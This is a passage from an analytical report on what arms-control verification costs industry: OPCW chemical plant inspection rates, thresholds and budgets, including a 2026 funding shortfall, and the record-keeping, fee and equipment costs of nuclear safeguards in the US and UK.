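The value of drug companies' secrets probably mattered more. Under Johnson's distinction between bulk and specialty chemicals, many drug companies resemble Dixie more than a maker of ethylene, because their products depend on methods that competitors cannot buy. Brock told Congress that one sample could give away a drug company's advantage. If the sample contains a living production strain, a competitor may be able to grow more of it. Covering a label or switching off a screen does not remove that risk.

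Company size alone does not explain the positions companies took on inspection. Large chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, while large drug companies opposed routine visits under the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. Both had the lawyers and compliance staff that Rumsfeld described.

Chemical companies came to accept inspections partly because they had helped draft the rules, spending years testing them and asking for changes before the Senate voted. Drug companies also lobbied negotiators, but for a much shorter time and partly in response to a model that others had designed for chemical plants. More time might have produced better protections for samples, but drug companies would still have lacked the commercial reason that chemical companies had to accept inspections, which came from the CWC's trade penalties.

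## How often are chemical plants inspected, and who presses for more or fewer?

In the latest published figures, American plants received 21 routine inspections in a year, or about one for every 31 declarations they filed. The expected cost of inspection is therefore roughly $400 a year per declaration, though it is higher for plants large enough to qualify for a visit. The number of inspections worldwide depends on the OPCW's budget. It fell from 241 a year before the pandemic to 210 planned for 2026, and it is doubtful that the OPCW can afford the 241 approved for 2027. Governments argue openly about how many inspections there should be, but chemical companies have said little in public, probably because so little money is at stake for them.

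### What the treaty allows

The CWC's Verification Annex sets higher thresholds for inspection than for declaration in most categories, so many of the plants that file declarations will never qualify for a routine inspection. It also limits how often inspectors may visit.

| Category | Activity that opens a site to routine inspection | Yearly limit per site | Yearly limit per country |
|---|---|---|---|
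| Schedule 1 | Any declared facility | No fixed number | None |
| Schedule 2 | More than 10 kg of BZ, 1 metric ton of PFIB or amiton, or 10 metric tons of any other Schedule 2 chemical | 2 | None |
| Schedule 3 | Producing more than 200 metric tons | 2 | Shared with OCPFs |
| OCPFs | Producing more than 200 metric tons | 2 | Shared with Schedule 3 |

The Schedule 2 thresholds for inspection are ten times those for declaration. A plant that handles 4 metric tons of thiodiglycol must file a declaration every year but is not subject to routine inspection.

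The shared limit for Schedule 3 and OCPF sites is three inspections plus 5% of the sites a country has declared in the two categories, up to a maximum of 20. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, since 5% of 340 is 17. Each site beyond that lowers the maximum chance that any other site is inspected. The table rounds down to whole inspections and assumes that no site is inspected twice.

| Declared Schedule 3 and OCPF sites | Most inspections in a year | Highest share of sites visited |
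|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 5.9% |
| 578 | 20 | 3.5% |
| 1,500 | 20 | 1.3% |

The fourth row uses the number of American filings for the two categories, as given in BIS's 2025 statement. Even if the OPCW used its full allowance of inspections in the United States, about 96% of those filings would not lead to an inspection that year.

China had received 25 inspections of civilian industry in 2026 by mid-November, and India received 24 in 2024. Under these limits, no more than 20 of each country's inspections can have been at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, so at least five of the Chinese inspections and four of the Indian ones must have been at Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 sites. The American total of 21 is slightly lower than either, so American firms do not seem to receive an unusual number of visits. Whether a Chinese or Indian plant is more likely to be chosen than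 an American one depends on how many plants qualify in each country.

### How the OPCW picks a site

The OPCW decides how often to visit Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites based on the risk that their chemicals and activities pose to the treaty. It chooses Schedule 3 and OCPF sites by a weighted random draw. The Annex requires the OPCW to take account of "equitable geographical distribution" and what it knows about each site. For OCPFs, the Annex also allows for proposals from member states, on a basis that the members must agree.

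Governments can reasonably disagree about what an equitable distribution of inspections is. Suppose that one country has 100 eligible sites, another has 300, and the OPCW has 12 inspections to divide between them. If it treats the countries equally, each receives six, and a site has a 6% chance of inspection in the smaller country and a 2% chance in the larger one. If it treats the sites equally, the countries receive three and nine, and every site has a 3% chance. The larger country receives 50% more inspections under the second method than under the first.

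The OPCW's real method is more complicated, but a change in it had a similar effect on the United States. BIS assumed 11 American inspections in 2007, and there were 21 in fiscal 2009, after the OPCW changed how it selected OCPF sites and sent more inspections to countries with many of them. At the average cost that companies reported for fiscal 2009, ten more inspections cost American industry about $97,000 a year, a small sum for the industry as a whole. A firm could not have foreseen the increase from its own activities or from the treaty's thresholds.

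### What the risk of inspection costs an American firm

The expected yearly cost of inspection is the cost of one inspection multiplied by the chance of receiving one. BIS's 2025 statement has 21 inspections and 644 declarations across the four categories, or a 3.3% chance per declaration. At BIS's average of $11,928 per inspection, the expected cost is about $390 a year. At the better-supported fiscal 2018 average, worth about $8,300 in 2025 dollars, it is about $270. Both figures are close to the roughly $300 a typical UDOC producer spends on its declaration.

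The number of inspectable American sites is smaller than 644, however, because some plants exceed the threshold for declaration but not the higher one for inspection, some sites file in more than one category, and BIS's count of filings includes amendments. Each inspectable site's chance of a visit is therefore higher than it would be if there were 644. BIS does not publish the number of inspectable sites, so the table shows how often a site would be inspected under different assumptions.

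| Inspectable sites as a share of filings | Number of sites | Chance of a visit each year | Expected cost at $11,928 | Expected cost at $8,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 644 | 3.3% | $390 | $270 |
| 50% | 322 | 6.5% | $780 | $540 |
| 25% | 161 | 13% | $1,560 | $1,080 |

The chance of inspection also varies by category. In 2018, according to OPCW (2023), inspectors visited 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 42 Schedule 2 sites, 19 Schedule 3 sites and 169 OCPFs worldwide. If the 21 American visits had the same mix, excluding Schedule 1, the chance per filing would be about 6% for Schedule 2, 2% for Schedule 3 and 3% for UDOCs. Schedule 2 inspections are also longer, so a Schedule 2 firm's expected cost would be more than twice a UDOC producer's.

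In most years a firm pays nothing for inspections, and occasionally it pays the full price, so its bill in any one year differs from the expected cost. If a site has a 3.3% chance of inspection each year, independent of other years, it has about a 28% chance of at least one inspection in ten years and a 4% chance of two or more. A manager at such a site could reasonably prepare very little until a notice arrives.

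### How the yearly total fell

Each year, the treaty's members meet as the Conference of the States Parties and approve a budget that specifies how many "Article VI" inspections (inspections of civilian industry) are planned. The table gives OPCW results for 2018 to 2022 and the plans for the following years.

| Year | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPFs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
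| 2018 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 169 | 241 |
| 2019 | 11 | 42 | 19 | 169 | 241 |
| 2020 | 7 | 16 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| 2021 | 13 | 22 | 7 | 38 | 80 |
| 2022 | 11 | 49 | 10 | 110 | 180 |
| 2023 plan | 11 | 49 | 10 | 130 | 200 |
| 2024 plan | 11 | 49 | 10 | 130 | 200 |
| 2025 plan | 11 | 49 | 10 | 130 | 200 |

The pandemic cut inspections by about two-thirds, and the total did not fully recover afterward. In November 2023, OPCW members approved 200 inspections a year for 2024 and 2025. They called this temporary and said they expected to return to 241 in 2026. But the 2026 budget provided for only 210, and the members put off the return to 241 until 2027.

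Between 2019 and the 2024 plan, total inspections fell by 17%. OCPF inspections fell by 23% and Schedule 3 inspections by almost half, but inspections of Schedule 2 sites, which handle more dangerous chemicals, rose from 42 to 49. Makers of ordinary organic chemicals therefore got most of the relief. If the OPCW returned to its 2019 total and mix, OCPF inspections would rise by 30%.

Travel costs are only a small part of the reason for having fewer inspections. For 2024, the OPCW expected to spend about €3.3 million on travel, interpreters, equipment shipping and rented rooms for 200 industry inspections, or €16,400 each. It expected an OCPF inspection to be the cheapest, at about €13,000, and a Schedule 2 inspection to cost about €23,800. These figures exclude the inspectors' pay, which is much larger. In 2022 the whole inspections program, which also covers chemical weapons sites, spent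 €15.8 million on staff and €2.9 million on travel.

On these figures, going from 210 to 241 inspections would cost the OPCW about €510,000 in travel and similar expenses, if it did not need more inspectors. The inspected companies would pay less. If plants everywhere spent what BIS reports for American ones, the 31 extra visits would cost them about $370,000 in total.

### The 2026 budget crisis

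The return to 241 inspections was conditional even before the crisis. Members approved the number in November 2025 but described the 2027 funding as preliminary and planned to reassess it in 2026. They expected unspent money from 2024 to cover the increase in their contributions. Most of this kind of surplus is money that members paid too late for the OPCW to use in the intended year, so the plan relied partly on late payments to fund inspections.

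In 2026 the missing payments became too large to manage in this way. The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the conference on November 23 that the organization lacked a quarter of its €83 million budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, a Reuters report (Deutsch, 2026), attributed the gap largely to the United States. Dallafior wrote in an email to staff that the OPCW's largest contributor had not yet paid its full contribution for the year.

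Dallafior also told the conference that she had instructed every unit of the secretariat to suspend operational activities from December 1 and review its plans for 2027, according to RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026). Industry inspections are an operational activity, so the pause probably affects any scheduled for December, and the 2026 total may fall short of 210.

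The effect on 2027 is not yet clear. The OPCW's Executive Council adopted a decision on the draft 2027 budget on October 7, according to *OPCW institutional documents*, the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalog of the organization's papers. But Dallafior later ordered the review of the 2027 plans. Even if the members confirmed the 241 inspections at their November conference, the OPCW would still need the cash to carry them out. The 2027 total is therefore unlikely to exceed 241 and may be lower.

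Cutting industry inspections would do little to close the gap. About €20 million is unpaid, and canceling all 210 inspections for a year would save only about €3.4 million in travel and related costs. To save more, the OPCW would have to cut staff. If it let inspectors go, the number of inspections could stay low for years, because it would have to hire and train replacements before it could do more.

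A long pause in inspections would save American plants little. If the worldwide total dropped to 80, as in 2021, and the American share stayed the same, the United States would receive about seven inspections instead of 21. At BIS's average cost per inspection, this would save its chemical industry about $167,000 a year.

Saving inspected chemical firms money does not appear to be the reason for the American arrears. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) describes a broader American halt in funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) places the dispute in a similar context and notes that the State Department had identified two WMD verification agencies as directly advancing American security and economic interests. Neither the size of the sums nor the scope of the cuts suggests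 that the government was acting for the inspected firms.

### Governments that want more inspections

India has argued most explicitly for 241 inspections. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, from October 2025, the Indian delegation regretted that the draft budget had only 210 inspections for 2026. It argued that the OPCW could carry out 241 without raising its budget in nominal terms, and that failing to do so would undermine the members' 2023 decision. At the conference the following month, the delegation accepted 210 for 2026 in *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, but urged the OPCW to keep to 241 in 2027.

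India describes its proposal as restoring the earlier number of inspections, not increasing it. The OPCW carried out 241 inspections in both 2018 and 2019, which supports that description. India also suggested two ways to fund the proposal, using the 2024 surplus and saving on administration. The second seems feasible on paper, because the travel and related costs of 31 inspections equal about 1% of the €47.5 million that the 2026 budget sets aside for international cooperation, administration and other costs outside verification. A saving that small would not solve a €20 million shortfall, but India made its proposal a year before the crisis.

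India asked for more inspections although it already receives many. It justified its position by the OPCW's core mandate and did not mention its own companies. The country limit may have given it another motive. If India already receives close to 20 inspections at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, most of any increase in those categories must go to other countries, and India's share of the total would fall. Without a breakdown of India's 24 inspections by category, this is only a guess.

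Britain also wants 241 inspections. In its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*, the UK government welcomed the return to that number, called industry verification a cornerstone of the treaty and asked for adequate resources. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the executive council of the OPCW*, it also backed efforts to strengthen verification in the Industry Cluster, the OPCW's forum for member states to discuss industry inspections. Britain receives about ten inspections a year, so a 15% increase, matching the worldwide rise, would bring it one or two more.

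These are governments' positions, and nothing in India's two statements suggests that chemical companies asked for them, though officials may well have consulted their industries beforehand. A government has its own reasons to want inspections, because visits to foreign plants help it check that other countries are complying, while its companies pay for the visits at home.

A government can support a high total number of inspections while objecting to how the OPCW distributes them. Spreading inspections evenly among countries benefits those with large chemical industries, while treating all plants alike benefits countries with few plants. The 2008-era change that doubled American inspections moved toward treating all plants alike. Raising the total to 241 would not settle which method is fairer.

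### What the chemical industry has said

The clearest public statement of the industry's views dates from November 2018, when René van Sloten of Cefic, the European Chemical Industry Council, addressed an OPCW review conference. He spoke for the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA), whose members account for more than 90% of world chemical sales. He said that after more than 3,600 industry inspections the system had proved largely effective and efficient, and he wanted governments to change it only in ways that would "reduce complexity, time or effort" (*Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, 2018).

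He did not say how many inspections there should be each year, or comment on repeat visits or sampling. The OPCW was then carrying out 241 a year, so his general satisfaction implies that the ICCA found that number acceptable, but not that it would have opposed a higher or lower one.

Van Sloten was more concerned about which plants the rules cover. Governments were discussing whether to include more mixtures and more chemicals made by biological processes, which he said would add thousands of inspectable facilities. This would matter more to companies than the yearly number of inspections because of the cost. At about $300 a filing, every thousand new declarations would cost industry $300,000 a year, nearly as much as the 31 disputed inspections. Firms new to the treaty would also have to learn its rules and check their output against its thresholds.

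He also rejected the idea that some sites are more relevant to the treaty than others. In his view, making chemical weapons takes political will, know-how and the resources to convert an existing plant or build a new one, so there are no objective criteria for ranking plants by how easily they could be converted. But he conceded that some sites might be better suited than others for engineering and economic reasons. That concession weakens his argument considerably, because inspectors would want to know which sites are better suited. The Annex already requires the OPCW to consider each site's characteristics.

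His objection to the extra reporting that a ranking would need is stronger. The OPCW's budget fixes the number of inspections, so better targeting would change only which firms receive them, yet every firm would have to supply more information. One more hour of work on each of the 492 American UDOC declarations would cost about $28,000 a year at BIS's rate, as much as two or three inspections. Firms with low-risk plants might still benefit if the ranking spared them most visits, which gives a trade association with a varied membership another reason not to take a position.

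Van Sloten regarded routine inspections mainly as a way to build confidence, because inspectors verify only what companies have declared. He assumed that no declared plant would break the treaty's core rules, and he wanted more attention paid to plants that should be declared but are not. This would suit firms that already comply, and it has some merit, because a government that wanted to hide production would be unwise to declare the plant. But if inspectors largely ignored declared plants, cheating there would become safer. Random visits discourage it even if they never uncover a violation.

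He also complained that many countries had not fully implemented the treaty, which puts companies in compliant countries at a disadvantage. Industry thus has its own complaint about how inspections are distributed, since a firm that files honestly may be inspected while a competitor in a country with weak enforcement may never appear on the OPCW's list. The ICCA proposed better national enforcement rather than fewer inspections for firms that comply.

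Public evidence of lobbying over inspection numbers is otherwise thin. Van Sloten spoke for associations, not individual companies, and did so before the pandemic cuts and the budget dispute. The industry has regular private access to the OPCW through a coordination group and a joint steering committee set up in 2014, so companies may have expressed views there that never became public. Companies argued more openly in 1997, when some feared bills of several hundred thousand dollars. A firm that expects to spend a few hundred dollars a year has little reason to lobby over whether the total should be 210 or 241 inspections.

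## What do record-keeping and routine inspections cost nuclear operators?

A nuclear operator under IAEA safeguards has far more ongoing paperwork than a chemical firm. The NRC estimates that an American operator selected for safeguards spends 780 hours a year on the records, while a chemical firm's typical UDOC declaration takes about five hours. British operators also pay most of their regulator's safeguards costs, which the government expected to total about £8 million a year across the industry. It is harder to tell how much of the work is due to safeguards, because a company that owns enriched uranium would weigh and record it anyway.

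### What the operator does all year

The work starts with design information, a description of the plant's layout, equipment and flows of nuclear material. The IAEA uses it to plan its checks, and the operator must update it when the plant changes. The operator then needs written accounting procedures. NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, from 2017, says these must cover how the operator measures its material, how precise the measurements are, how it takes a physical inventory and how it estimates losses it cannot measure.

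Operators also have to compare their measurements with the shipper's. Suppose a supplier records a delivery as 1,500 kg of uranium and the plant's scale shows 1,498.8 kg. The operator records both figures and works out whether measurement error could explain the 1.2 kg difference. If not, someone has to investigate. An inspector can use the plant's operating records, such as calibration records for tanks and instruments, to check how the operator arrived at its numbers.

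The government passes the results to the IAEA. Under the British arrangements, it must report changes in inventory within 30 days of the end of each month, and send a material balance and a list of the material present within 30 days of a physical stocktake. Operators therefore have to finish their own reports earlier. An American operator has 20 days to answer a query about a report, and must telephone the NRC immediately if a significant amount of material may be missing. The operator keeps the accounting records for five years and the current procedures until its license ends or it leaves the safeguards program.

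Inspectors then check this work at the plant. If an inspector arrives without notice, an American operator has to call the NRC, whose staff must accompany the inspector. The IAEA repays almost none of these costs.

### The 1979 forecast

In the late 1970s, as the United States prepared to open civilian plants to the IAEA, the NRC commissioned a brief study of what its draft rule, 10 CFR Part 75, would cost. For the study, *Estimated Incremental Costs for NRC Licensees to Implement the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (1979), the Pacific Northwest Laboratory sent a survey and a list of assumptions to 25 operators, some with more than one facility, and collected most of the answers by telephone. More than 20 operators, representing ten types of facility, supplied estimates, which the laboratory combined with its own cost analyses.

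The table gives its results for all eligible operators together. The last column uses consumer prices, which rose about 4.4-fold between 1979 and 2025.

| Cost to all eligible operators | 1979 dollars | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up, once | $1.9–7.2 million | $8–32 million |
| Accounting and reporting, each year | $0.5–1.4 million | $2.2–6.2 million |
| Inspections, each year | $80,000–160,000 | $350,000–700,000 |

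Paperwork thus cost six to nine times as much as inspections, comparing low estimates with low and high with high. The main reason is that the accounting figure covered every eligible operator, while the laboratory assumed the IAEA would do only limited inspections. That assumption was sensible because the IAEA has little reason to use scarce inspectors to prove that a country with nuclear weapons is not diverting civilian material to make them. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Cost of Implementing the Additional Protocol* (2004), the IAEA had inspected only 19 American facilities since 1981, out of roughly 245 the government had offered.

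The ratio is therefore a poor guide to costs at a plant that inspectors visit often. The IAEA's cap for a plant with 400 effective kilograms of material is 600 inspector-days a year. If a plant received all 600 and one employee spent eight hours on each, escorting alone would cost about $325,000 a year at the $67.82 an hour used earlier for chemical plants. That is nearly as much as the study's low estimate for the whole American industry.

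The start-up estimate is the least certain, since its upper end is almost four times its lower end. Operators were estimating the cost of a rule that the NRC had only proposed, and they had a reason to guess high. Such early estimates can be far off. The government's forecast for chemical inspections, for example, was at least eight times too high.

### What the NRC estimates now

Four of the 256 eligible American operators are currently selected for safeguards, and the NRC expects to add a fifth. In its 2026 *Final Supporting Statement for Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations*, the NRC estimates that each selected operator spends 780 hours a year on material accounting and 12 on keeping sensitive design information available for the IAEA to examine, or about 15 hours a week in total.

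The NRC values each hour at $317, the average hourly cost of its own professional staff, which it uses to set fees and which includes much more than wages. At that rate, the work costs about $251,000 per operator. At $67.82 an hour, a rate based on a civil servant's wage, it costs about $54,000. The true figure is probably between the two, because nuclear accounting specialists may well cost more than a civil servant on that wage.

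The hour estimates may also be rough. NRC's *Draft Summary of Information Collection Request* (2005) estimated 400 hours per operator. By 2017 the estimate had risen to 780, and it hasn't changed since. For the latest renewal, the NRC emailed three fuel-fabrication plants and one enrichment plant for their views. None commented, which is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

In December 2025, NRC's *Information Collection* (2025) put the national total at 3,234 hours. The final statement raised it to 4,026 because it counts five record-keepers instead of the draft's four, and each operator's share is 792 hours. The final statement nevertheless describes the burden as unchanged.

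Neither total includes the forms for transfers, inventories and material balances, which the NRC estimates separately, or the work of hosting inspectors, which has no line in the NRC's tables for Part 75. A selected operator's full safeguards workload must therefore be larger than 792 hours.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's nuclear program proved more advanced than inspections of its declared sites had suggested. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, including some that hold no nuclear material. The US version took effect in January 2009. According to the NRC, the United States adopted the full model text to show that its commercial nuclear industry would accept the same burdens as others.

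NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) added the protocol's new duties to US regulations. Where they apply, operators supply a site map and information about the buildings. They also report on activities such as fuel-cycle research, manufacturing, uranium mining and trade in certain equipment. If nothing has changed since the last report, they can file a "no change" report. They can also explain in advance why the government should manage inspectors' access to a location, for example to protect trade secrets.

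Filings under the Additional Protocol take little time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. - International Atomic Energy Agency Safeguards*, a notice about the forms, estimates that 549 respondents spend a total of 920 hours a year on them, with each response taking between 23 minutes and six hours. The average is about 1.7 hours a year per respondent, worth roughly $114 at $67.82 an hour. The total for all respondents is worth about $62,000 a year.

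This fits the Congressional Budget Office's forecast that the cost to nuclear facilities would be "minimal". The office relied on industry sources, who said operators already kept the necessary information and had experience of similar inspections. Companies usually have a reason to exaggerate the cost of a new rule, so their low estimate is fairly convincing.

The office expected the federal government to spend far more: $20–30 million to start and $10–15 million a year afterward. Much of this would pay for "vulnerability assessments", in which specialists work out what inspectors might learn at a site and how to protect that information. An assessment at an Energy Department site would take about ten engineers a week and cost around $220,000. The Defense Department expected to pay $80,000 to $400,000 for each of its assessments, which would cover sites such as universities and factories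 that did military work. A company that had to buy its own assessment would spend more than a thousand times what the average respondent spends on the forms.

Visits under the protocol were also likely to be rare. The office assumed that about ten inspectors would spend a day at one additional commercial site each month. About 775 sites could be subject to the protocol, not counting some 1,000 abandoned uranium mines, so the average site would have about a 1.5% chance of a visit each year. If a visit cost the company $10,800, the same as the illustrative UDOC inspection, the expected cost per site would be about $170 a year.

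### Britain builds its own system

Until the end of 2020, British operators reported to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which inspected civilian nuclear material in its member states and worked alongside the IAEA. When Britain left, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which already regulated nuclear safety and security, took over safeguards too. In *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) estimated what the change would cost operators.

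BEIS expected operators to spend £510,000 to £820,000 in total on the transition, with a central estimate of £650,000. About £590,000 of this was for the accountancy and control plan, a new document that sets out who is responsible for a site's nuclear material and how they measure and record it. Operators already had written procedures for much of this, and European guidance from 2009 had recommended such a plan. The new rules required operators to have a plan, get ONR's approval for it and follow it.

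Following the plan would cost operators a further £60,000 to £100,000 a year in total, with a central estimate of £80,000. The central estimates average a one-off £6,500 plus £800 a year for each of the roughly 100 facilities covered. Large plants must have paid much more than the average and small laboratories much less.

These figures have a better basis than most in this field, since companies responsible for about 80% of British safeguards activity supplied cost data. But they depend on operators opening their accounts with a book inventory, which BEIS allowed. Industry warned that a full physical stocktake would cost significantly more. BEIS also assumed that the number of inspections would stay the same, so it entered their additional cost as zero. Hosting inspectors took staff time, but operators had already been spending that time under Euratom.

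### Charging operators for their regulator

Taxpayers had funded Euratom's inspectors through the EU budget, at no charge to operators. The British government paid for the new system at first, then began charging operators in April 2022. BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020) forecast that the regulator's costs over the following ten years would be £123 million, including inflation and a 20% margin in case the budget was too optimistic.

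| Operator or site | Main activity | Forecast cost over ten years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellafield | Nuclear waste, storage and cleanup | £59 million | £5.9 million |
| Capenhurst | Uranium enrichment | £26 million | £2.6 million |
| EDF | Power stations | £9 million | £0.9 million |
| Dounreay | Cleanup of a former research site | £9 million | £0.9 million |
| Springfields | Fuel manufacture | £9 million | £0.9 million |
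| Magnox | Closed power stations | £6 million | £0.6 million |
| Small holders | Research and other small-scale uses | £6 million | £0.6 million |

BEIS expected EDF, which ran all of Britain's working nuclear power stations, to cost the regulator about a third as much as the single site at Capenhurst. The likely reason is that power stations hold fuel in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count, while the enrichment plant at Capenhurst processes uranium as a gas, which staff have to weigh and sample.

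The fees are small compared with a power station's income. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time generates about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year, worth roughly £394 million at an assumed price of £50 per megawatt-hour. EDF's expected fee for all its stations would be about 0.2% of that one reactor's revenue.

ONR divides its costs according to how much time its front-line staff spend on each operator. An operator that takes up 10% of that time also pays 10% of the overheads. Operators therefore save money by keeping accurate records and answering questions quickly. ONR's estimated rate was £980 per person-day, so an error that took three person-days to resolve would cost the operator about £2,900.

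The operators who would have to pay the fees opposed them. BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations* (2021) summarizes 11 responses to the consultation, including five from large businesses. Respondents argued that the state should pay for safeguards because they fulfill its international commitments. Some worried about the effect on investment and competitiveness, or thought the estimated costs looked high given that the regulator could combine safeguards with its safety and security work.

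The government replied that a nuclear industry cannot exist without regulation, that operators already paid for safety and security regulation, and that Finland and Canada also charged for safeguards. These are reasonable grounds for charging something, but Britain had chosen to match Euratom's standards, which require more frequent reports and inspections than the IAEA does. BEIS had rejected a cheaper system that met only the IAEA's requirements, partly because it might look like a weaker commitment. British operators are therefore paying for more than the country's international obligations require.

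Operators won a small concession when the government agreed to pay for ONR's reporting under the Additional Protocol and nuclear trade agreements, which it valued at £0.6 million a year. According to BEIS's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations 2021* (2021), this raised the government's contribution to about £1.4 million out of yearly costs of £9.5 million. Operators would pay the remaining £8.1 million, more than half of it from state-owned sites such as Sellafield. This was a forecast, and actual bills depend on how much time ONR spends on each operator.

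Even so, the forecast fees are about 100 times the £80,000 a year that operators expected to spend on the new accounting requirements. The decision about who would pay the regulator therefore affected their costs far more than the change in the rules.

The comparable charge in the United States is much smaller. The NRC expects to spend 518 staff hours a year reviewing the information it collects under Part 75, at a cost of about $164,000. In 2017 it said it recovered this cost in full through fees on operators. Britain's charge is larger mainly because ONR runs a complete inspection and accounting system for the whole industry, while the American figure covers only a review of paperwork from a few operators.

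British operators objected to details of new reporting rules as well as to fees. In 2025 the government proposed that operators use the IAEA's own questionnaires instead of the existing design-information forms, keep many records for 30 years instead of 5, and report design changes within 15 days instead of 30. DESNZ's *Nuclear Safeguards* (2026) reports that operators generally wanted more than the two years offered for switching forms, because they would have to update management systems and training, and some of the new questions differed from the old ones. The government gave them three years and set the deadline for reporting design changes at 23 days, which leaves ONR a week to check a report before Britain's own 30-day deadline.

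### How much of this work is extra?

Even without a treaty, operators would need to know how much nuclear material they have. Enriched uranium is expensive, so buyers and sellers weigh and test it. Too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction, and a missing container might mean theft. An estimate of what safeguards cost therefore depends on what the operator would have done without them.

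Suppose the staff of a nuclear plant spend 10,000 hours a year measuring and recording nuclear material. They would spend 8,000 of those hours anyway for safety, security and business reasons. An existing regional system like Euratom requires another 1,800, and a new national rule requires the remaining 200. In the table, each hour costs $67.82.

| Baseline | Hours that count as a safeguards cost | Yearly cost |
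|---|---|---|
| No measuring at all | 10,000 | $678,000 |
| Measuring only for safety, security and business | 2,000 | $136,000 |
| Measuring under the existing regional system | 200 | $14,000 |

All three answers are correct, but to different questions. The 1979 study examined the extra cost of IAEA safeguards, which is closest to the middle row. BEIS's £80,000 a year corresponds to the bottom row because British operators already followed Euratom's rules, so quoting it as the cost of safeguards would be a serious mistake. An industry that did not already measure what a treaty required it to count would face costs closer to the top row.

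BEIS also considered what would happen if Britain left Euratom and put nothing in its place. Operators could no longer import fuel or parts, and power stations would eventually close. Compared with that outcome, safeguards save operators money, because they depend on trade that other countries allow only under safeguards. This comparison explains why operators accept the system, but it does not measure the hours they spend on it.

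The NRC does not say how much of its 780 hours is extra work and how much operators would do anyway, but British figures allow a rough check. ONR expected to need about 7,200 person-days a year for the whole industry, and Capenhurst's share of the costs implies that about 1,500 of those were for that plant. The NRC's 792 hours are only about 100 person-days. An enrichment plant could hardly do all its accounting in a fifteenth of the time its regulator spends overseeing it, so the American figure probably covers only the extra work, or else it is much too low.

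Even the middle row can understate what a treaty costs. National rules already require much of the accounting that operators would do "anyway", and governments may have written some of those rules with their treaty obligations in mind. Business records may also be less exact than safeguards require. For example, a company might accept its supplier's weight for a delivery, but safeguards require it to take its own measurement, estimate the error and explain any difference from the supplier's figure.

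### Small holders and large plants

The burden is much lighter for organizations with little nuclear material. Six small holders in Puerto Rico and other US Caribbean territories fall under a separate safeguards agreement. The NRC estimates that each spends eight hours a year on accounting, plus a one-time effort of less than three hours to write its procedures. At $67.82 an hour, the accounting costs each holder about $540 a year, roughly a hundredth of the equivalent cost for a large operator.

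In Britain, a site with less than one effective kilogram of nuclear material pays no safeguards fees and can use a simpler reporting system, unless it is a reactor, a fuel plant or another listed type of facility. By the IAEA's formula, one effective kilogram is 1 kg of plutonium, 400 kg of uranium enriched to 5%, or 10 metric tons of natural uranium. Many of the sites that qualify belong to businesses with fewer than 50 employees.

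The exemption costs the government little, because small holders account for only about 5% of the regulator's expenses. Larger operators supported it, provided that the government covered the difference instead of adding it to their bills. BEIS also worried that a laboratory that had to pay to attend ONR's planned workshops on the rules might stay away, then break the rules by accident. To avoid charges, a new user of nuclear material might even not tell the regulator that it existed.

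## What do installed equipment and production stoppages cost nuclear operators?

Record-keeping takes some of a nuclear operator's staff time every week, while equipment and stoppages cost little for most of the year but sometimes a great deal at once. The IAEA estimates that safeguards can add as little as 0.1% to the capital cost of a new power reactor if designers plan for them early. Adding equipment later costs more, though few published accounts include a figure. Stoppages matter most at plants that handle loose nuclear material, which may have to shut down about once a year so that staff can clean out the equipment and measure the material. In the example below, five lost days cost a fuel plant $2.1 million, nearly 40 times the $54,000 estimated earlier for an American operator's yearly accounting work.

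### What the IAEA installs and what the operator provides

An ordinary power reactor needs fairly little equipment. Cameras record the reactor hall and the spent fuel pond, and seals on hatches and fuel channels show whether anyone has opened them. Plants that process loose material may also have unattended radiation monitors, which detect gamma rays or neutrons as nuclear material moves past. Data links can send the images and measurements to the IAEA, along with signals that show whether each device is working.

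The operator provides most of what a device needs to work, even when the IAEA owns it. The table draws on IAEA guidance for designers of reactors (2014) and fuel plants (2017).

| Equipment | What the operator provides |
|---|---|
| Cameras | Mounting points, a clear view, and lighting day and night |
| Seals | Attachment points built into the structure, and room to replace the seals |
| Radiation monitors | Steady power and protection from heat, damp and dust |
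| Electronics and data links | A clean space with controlled access, cable routes and backup power |
| Inspectors' portable instruments | Storage, a quiet place to measure and sometimes liquid nitrogen for cooling |

Electricity for the equipment costs very little. Cable routes can be expensive, because installing them in a finished plant may require drilling through a thick wall or the reactor's containment structure. Servicing also takes staff time. If technicians come twice a year and two employees spend a day with them each time, that is 32 hours a year, or about $2,200 at the $67.82 an hour used earlier.

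Staff also have to avoid disturbing the equipment. They must not park a crane in front of a camera or switch off the wrong circuit, and the IAEA warns against using its equipment as a stepladder. A mistake can interrupt the "continuity of knowledge", the IAEA's assurance that nothing has changed since its last check. Inspectors may then have to measure the same material again, which takes more of the plant's time than the mistake did.

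Governments sometimes bill the IAEA for equipment installation and sometimes do not, according to Shea's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* (2006). The operator may pass its share of the cost on to customers.

### Stopping to count

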